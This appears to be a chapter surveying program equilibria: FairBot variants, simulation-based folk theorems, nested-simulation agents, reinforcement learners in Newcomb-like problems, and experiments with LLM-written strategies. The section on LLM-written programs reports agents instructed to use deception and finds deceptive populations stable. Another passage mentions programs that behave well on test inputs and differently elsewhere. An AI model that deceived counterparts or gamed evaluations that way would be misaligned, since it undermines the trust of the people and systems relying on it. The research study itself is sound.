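A program that plays against ε-grounded FairBot gets the same input whether it is playing for real or FairBot is simulating it. If it can't tell the difference, it cooperates with the same probability q in both cases. FairBot then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the opponent gets 3c on average when it cooperates and 1 + 3c when it defects, so it expects

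3c + 1 − q = 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε)

This rises with q as long as ε is below 2/3, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which yields 3. When ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.15. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, full cooperation would be the best reply only for ε up to 1/3.

Unlike the proof-based FairBot, Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so its expected payoff against DefectBot is 0.95 instead of 1. But it can play against programs that nobody knows how to analyse, such as large neural networks, because it only has to run them.

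*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds of FairBot also cooperate with each other, and that this is an equilibrium. If the proof-based program cooperates, Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, because it either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program's move. The Löbian argument for two proof-based FairBots therefore works here too.

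### Adding a third player

Tennenholtz's folk theorem relies on programs that compare texts. Programs that run each other are less fragile because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how many of Tennenholtz's outcomes such programs can sustain.

In the general form of Oesterheld's design, the program applies some rule to the simulated move instead of copying it. Two such programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game. The innermost run makes the first move, each run outside it replies to the previous move, and the real move comes last. But each run has access only to the move just before its own, which limits what the programs can enforce, even with two players.

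With three players, each program has two opponents. If each run stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than 1 when ε is below one half, and the number of simulations can then grow forever. With ε = 0.05, the process would end only about 5% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues give an example where simulating one randomly chosen opponent fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. If player 1 guesses wrong, it punishes the wrong player and gives 3 to the one who defected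 unprovoked.

The solution is to choose the depth of the simulation first. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many, T, come before the first number below ε. If T is 0, the program moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, at every earlier step of the imaginary game. It passes them its random sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front, so programs of the same design find a smaller T. The simulations must therefore end, and each program has the whole history, including who defected first.

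The programs finish with probability 1, but when ε is small their expected running time is infinite because many branches repeat the same simulation. If the programs store and reuse their results, the expected time becomes finite.

In the most powerful version, all the programs read the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any payoffs available from a joint lottery over the players' moves, provided each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. A player might try to escape punishment with a program that bases its move on private random numbers. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether a program's move depends on such numbers. The other programs therefore check only whether it reads them, and can punish it if it does.

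Some of these outcomes cannot be reached without a shared sequence. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but this stops a defector only if two pirates do it, in which case each of the three gets 9.

Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and the other two hire a lawyer whenever their simulations show a defection. Each sees a defection 3/4 of the time, but they draw their random numbers separately, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate's expected payoff is 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. With shared randomness, the other two can coordinate their punishment, and cooperation by all three becomes an equilibrium.

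Some games don't need this coordination. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The game in which player 1 moves 3 from one player to another is one example. If player 2 defects, she gains 5, but loses 3 from player 1's punishment and 3 from player 3's defection, each with probability at least 1 − ε. On average, she therefore gains nothing by defecting if ε is at most 1/6. For games in general, programs that rely only on simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness, and nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes they can achieve.

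### Agents that may be inside a simulation

The players in these games are the people who submit the programs. Kovarik and colleagues treat the simulated agents as players too. They imagine a device that simulates two agents playing a prisoner's dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they move.

A single simulation doesn't help. Agents who have watched one know that they are real and that neither can influence the other's move, so they defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too, as well as the agents inside their simulation, and so on. Each request fails with a small probability p, such as 1%, so the nesting eventually ends. The innermost pair moves without seeing anything. The next pair sees those moves before making its own, and this continues outwards to the real pair. All the agents, simulated or not, care only about the payoffs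 from the real pair's moves.

This turns out to be equivalent to repeating the game forever. The real pair sees exactly k nested simulations with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. If uₖ is an agent's expected payoff from the moves the pair makes after seeing k simulations, its overall expected payoff is

Σ p(1 − p)ᵏ uₖ

where k runs from 0 upwards. Economists use the same sum for an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts 1 − p times as much as the one before. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply here too.

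The equivalence also holds from the point of view of an agent inside the game. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and one of them has watched k simulations in which everybody cooperated. An agent can be in this position whenever there are at least k simulations, and it is real only if there are exactly k, so the probability that it is real is p. If it is real, it gains 1 by defecting. If it is simulated, the real agents will see the defection and defect too, so it loses 2. When p is 1%, defecting has an expected gain of 0.01 and an expected loss of 1.98. Cooperating is at least as good whenever p is 2/3 or less, the same threshold as for ε-grounded FairBot.

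All this works only if the device reproduces the agents faithfully and the agents cannot tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues accept that the second condition can be a problem. Duclaux and colleagues prove a related result about programs with partial information about each other. If each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes, equilibria in which nobody randomises produce only the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. One way a player can do this is to write a program that behaves well on the inputs used to test it and differently on all others.

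The agents also must not know of any maximum number of simulations. If they did, an agent that had seen the maximum would know it was real and defect. Cooperation would then unravel back to the innermost pair, as in Spohn's game of 100 rounds.

Even when every assumption holds, the agents may cooperate on terms that are bad for one of them. Kovarik and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one agent must accept the other's defection whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. Repeated games also have such equilibria, and nested simulation does not remove them.

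### Learning from rewards

A programmer chose the rule that ε-grounded FairBot follows, but a reinforcement learning agent finds its own rule by trial and error. A simple learner estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates as it goes. In 2021 James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied how such learners behave in Newcomb-like environments, where rewards depend on the agent's policy (the probability with which it takes each action) as well as on the action it takes.

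They proved that the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that policy. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the learner's policy but not when it will experiment. A learner that nearly always takes one box nearly always finds $1,000,000. On the rare occasions when it tries both boxes, it finds $1,001,000. It eventually estimates that taking both boxes pays more, so it can't settle on taking one. It can settle on taking both, which earns it about $1,000 each time. If the predictor could also foresee the experiments, taking both boxes would always look worse, and the learner could settle on taking one.

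So Jeffrey's test describes the policies these learners can converge to, although nobody programmed it into them. But they may not converge at all. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting if the agent may randomise, but that in some problems learners normally can't converge to it.

Death in Damascus shows why. With the values used earlier, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with a probability of 0.45. But a learner that experiments less over time ends up going to one city almost every time, unless its estimates for the two are exactly equal. Death learns to wait there, the estimate for that city falls, and the learner switches to the other, where the same thing happens. A learner could instead vary its probabilities smoothly with the difference between its estimates. But if it becomes more decisive over time, as learners usually must to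 stop making mistakes in ordinary problems, small random changes in its estimates will eventually make it choose one city almost every time.

This is the first kind of loop, in which every answer undermines itself. The learner repeats this loop without reasoning about Death or itself, so forbidding self-prediction, as Levi and Gaifman do, would not help. The results concern simple learners that estimate the value of each action, so they don't establish that every trained system will behave this way.

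### Programs written by language models

Before language models could write code, program games with unrestricted code went badly. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code worked so poorly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random. A later tournament gave entrants a built-in way to simulate their opponents safely.

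Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could do better. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time with comments removed and strategy names hidden, and 84% of the time with nearly every name in the code scrambled. The models did worse on programs that use randomness. The opponent in this test doesn't read code, so a high score doesn't show that a model can predict what two programs will do when each depends on the other.

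In a second experiment, the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents each submitted a program to play ten rounds, saw the opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program, until each had written ten. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

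The programs used the opponent's code most in the first set of rounds, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which avoids endless simulation because it only has to remember the opponent's last move. The agents still adapted to each other from one program to the next. GPT-4o, which judged the programs, classified only 9.9% of the later ones as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In a second game, collecting coins on a grid, one program simulated its opponent, but it looked only one move ahead and used a simple fixed rule to predict the reply.

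Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread through a population. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. This resembles the second kind of loop, in which several outcomes are self-sustaining and the starting point determines which one occurs. But here the cause is selection among types of agent, and no program has to predict itself.

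Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the rewriting systematic in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. In their method, o4-mini reads one player's program and writes a best reply to it for the other player. It tests the reply, uses any error messages and the resulting payoffs to improve it, and then does the same for the first player. The method quickly found the best outcome in three games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs immediately reached the best combined payoff, 22.

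The method did less well on a harder task, in which two agents had to find food on a grid and pick up each item together. Some individual runs came close to 0.554, roughly the best score observed, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. Some steps had no score because the code contained errors and wouldn't run. The method therefore returned the programs from step 16, which had the best average.

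The failures in this experiment look like ordinary errors. The finished programs don't take the opponent's code as input, so they can't simulate each other endlessly. Alternating best replies could in principle cycle, as the decisions of the man in Damascus do. But the two agents here share their rewards in fixed proportions, so a true best reply would never lower their combined score. When the score fell, either o4-mini had written a worse program or the test runs were unlucky. Lin and colleagues did not include a game like matching pennies, in which best replies would alternate forever.

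Glass uses short documents in plain English as strategies instead of programs. A language model reads two of them and decides how the first would treat the second. One player has an endowment of 60 and must either share it equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 made 81 decisions, covering every pairing of nine strategies in both roles, including each strategy against itself. The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with Mirror. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing.

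When two other models repeated the judging, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were also ordinary errors, on borderline questions such as whether a strategy counts as rewarding exploiters. In another ordinary error, a safety filter wrongly flagged a harmless strategy as a cybersecurity risk and stopped Claude Fable 5 from making eight of the decisions, so another model made them.

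When Mirror meets a copy of itself, however, there is a real loop. As with two copies of N, both answers are consistent with its rule, but all three models resolved the case in favour of sharing. Glass attributes this result to the judge, not the strategy. The judge acts much like a shared reflective oracle. If two players used different judges, and only one judge resolved such cases in favour of sharing, one Mirror could share while the other kept everything.

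Some of Glass's strategies are designed to end the regress themselves. One treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares, which a judge can usually work out without circular reasoning. Another shares if copies of the recipient would cooperate with one another. This works for most recipients, but if the recipient is Mirror, the judge again has to decide what two Mirrors would do.
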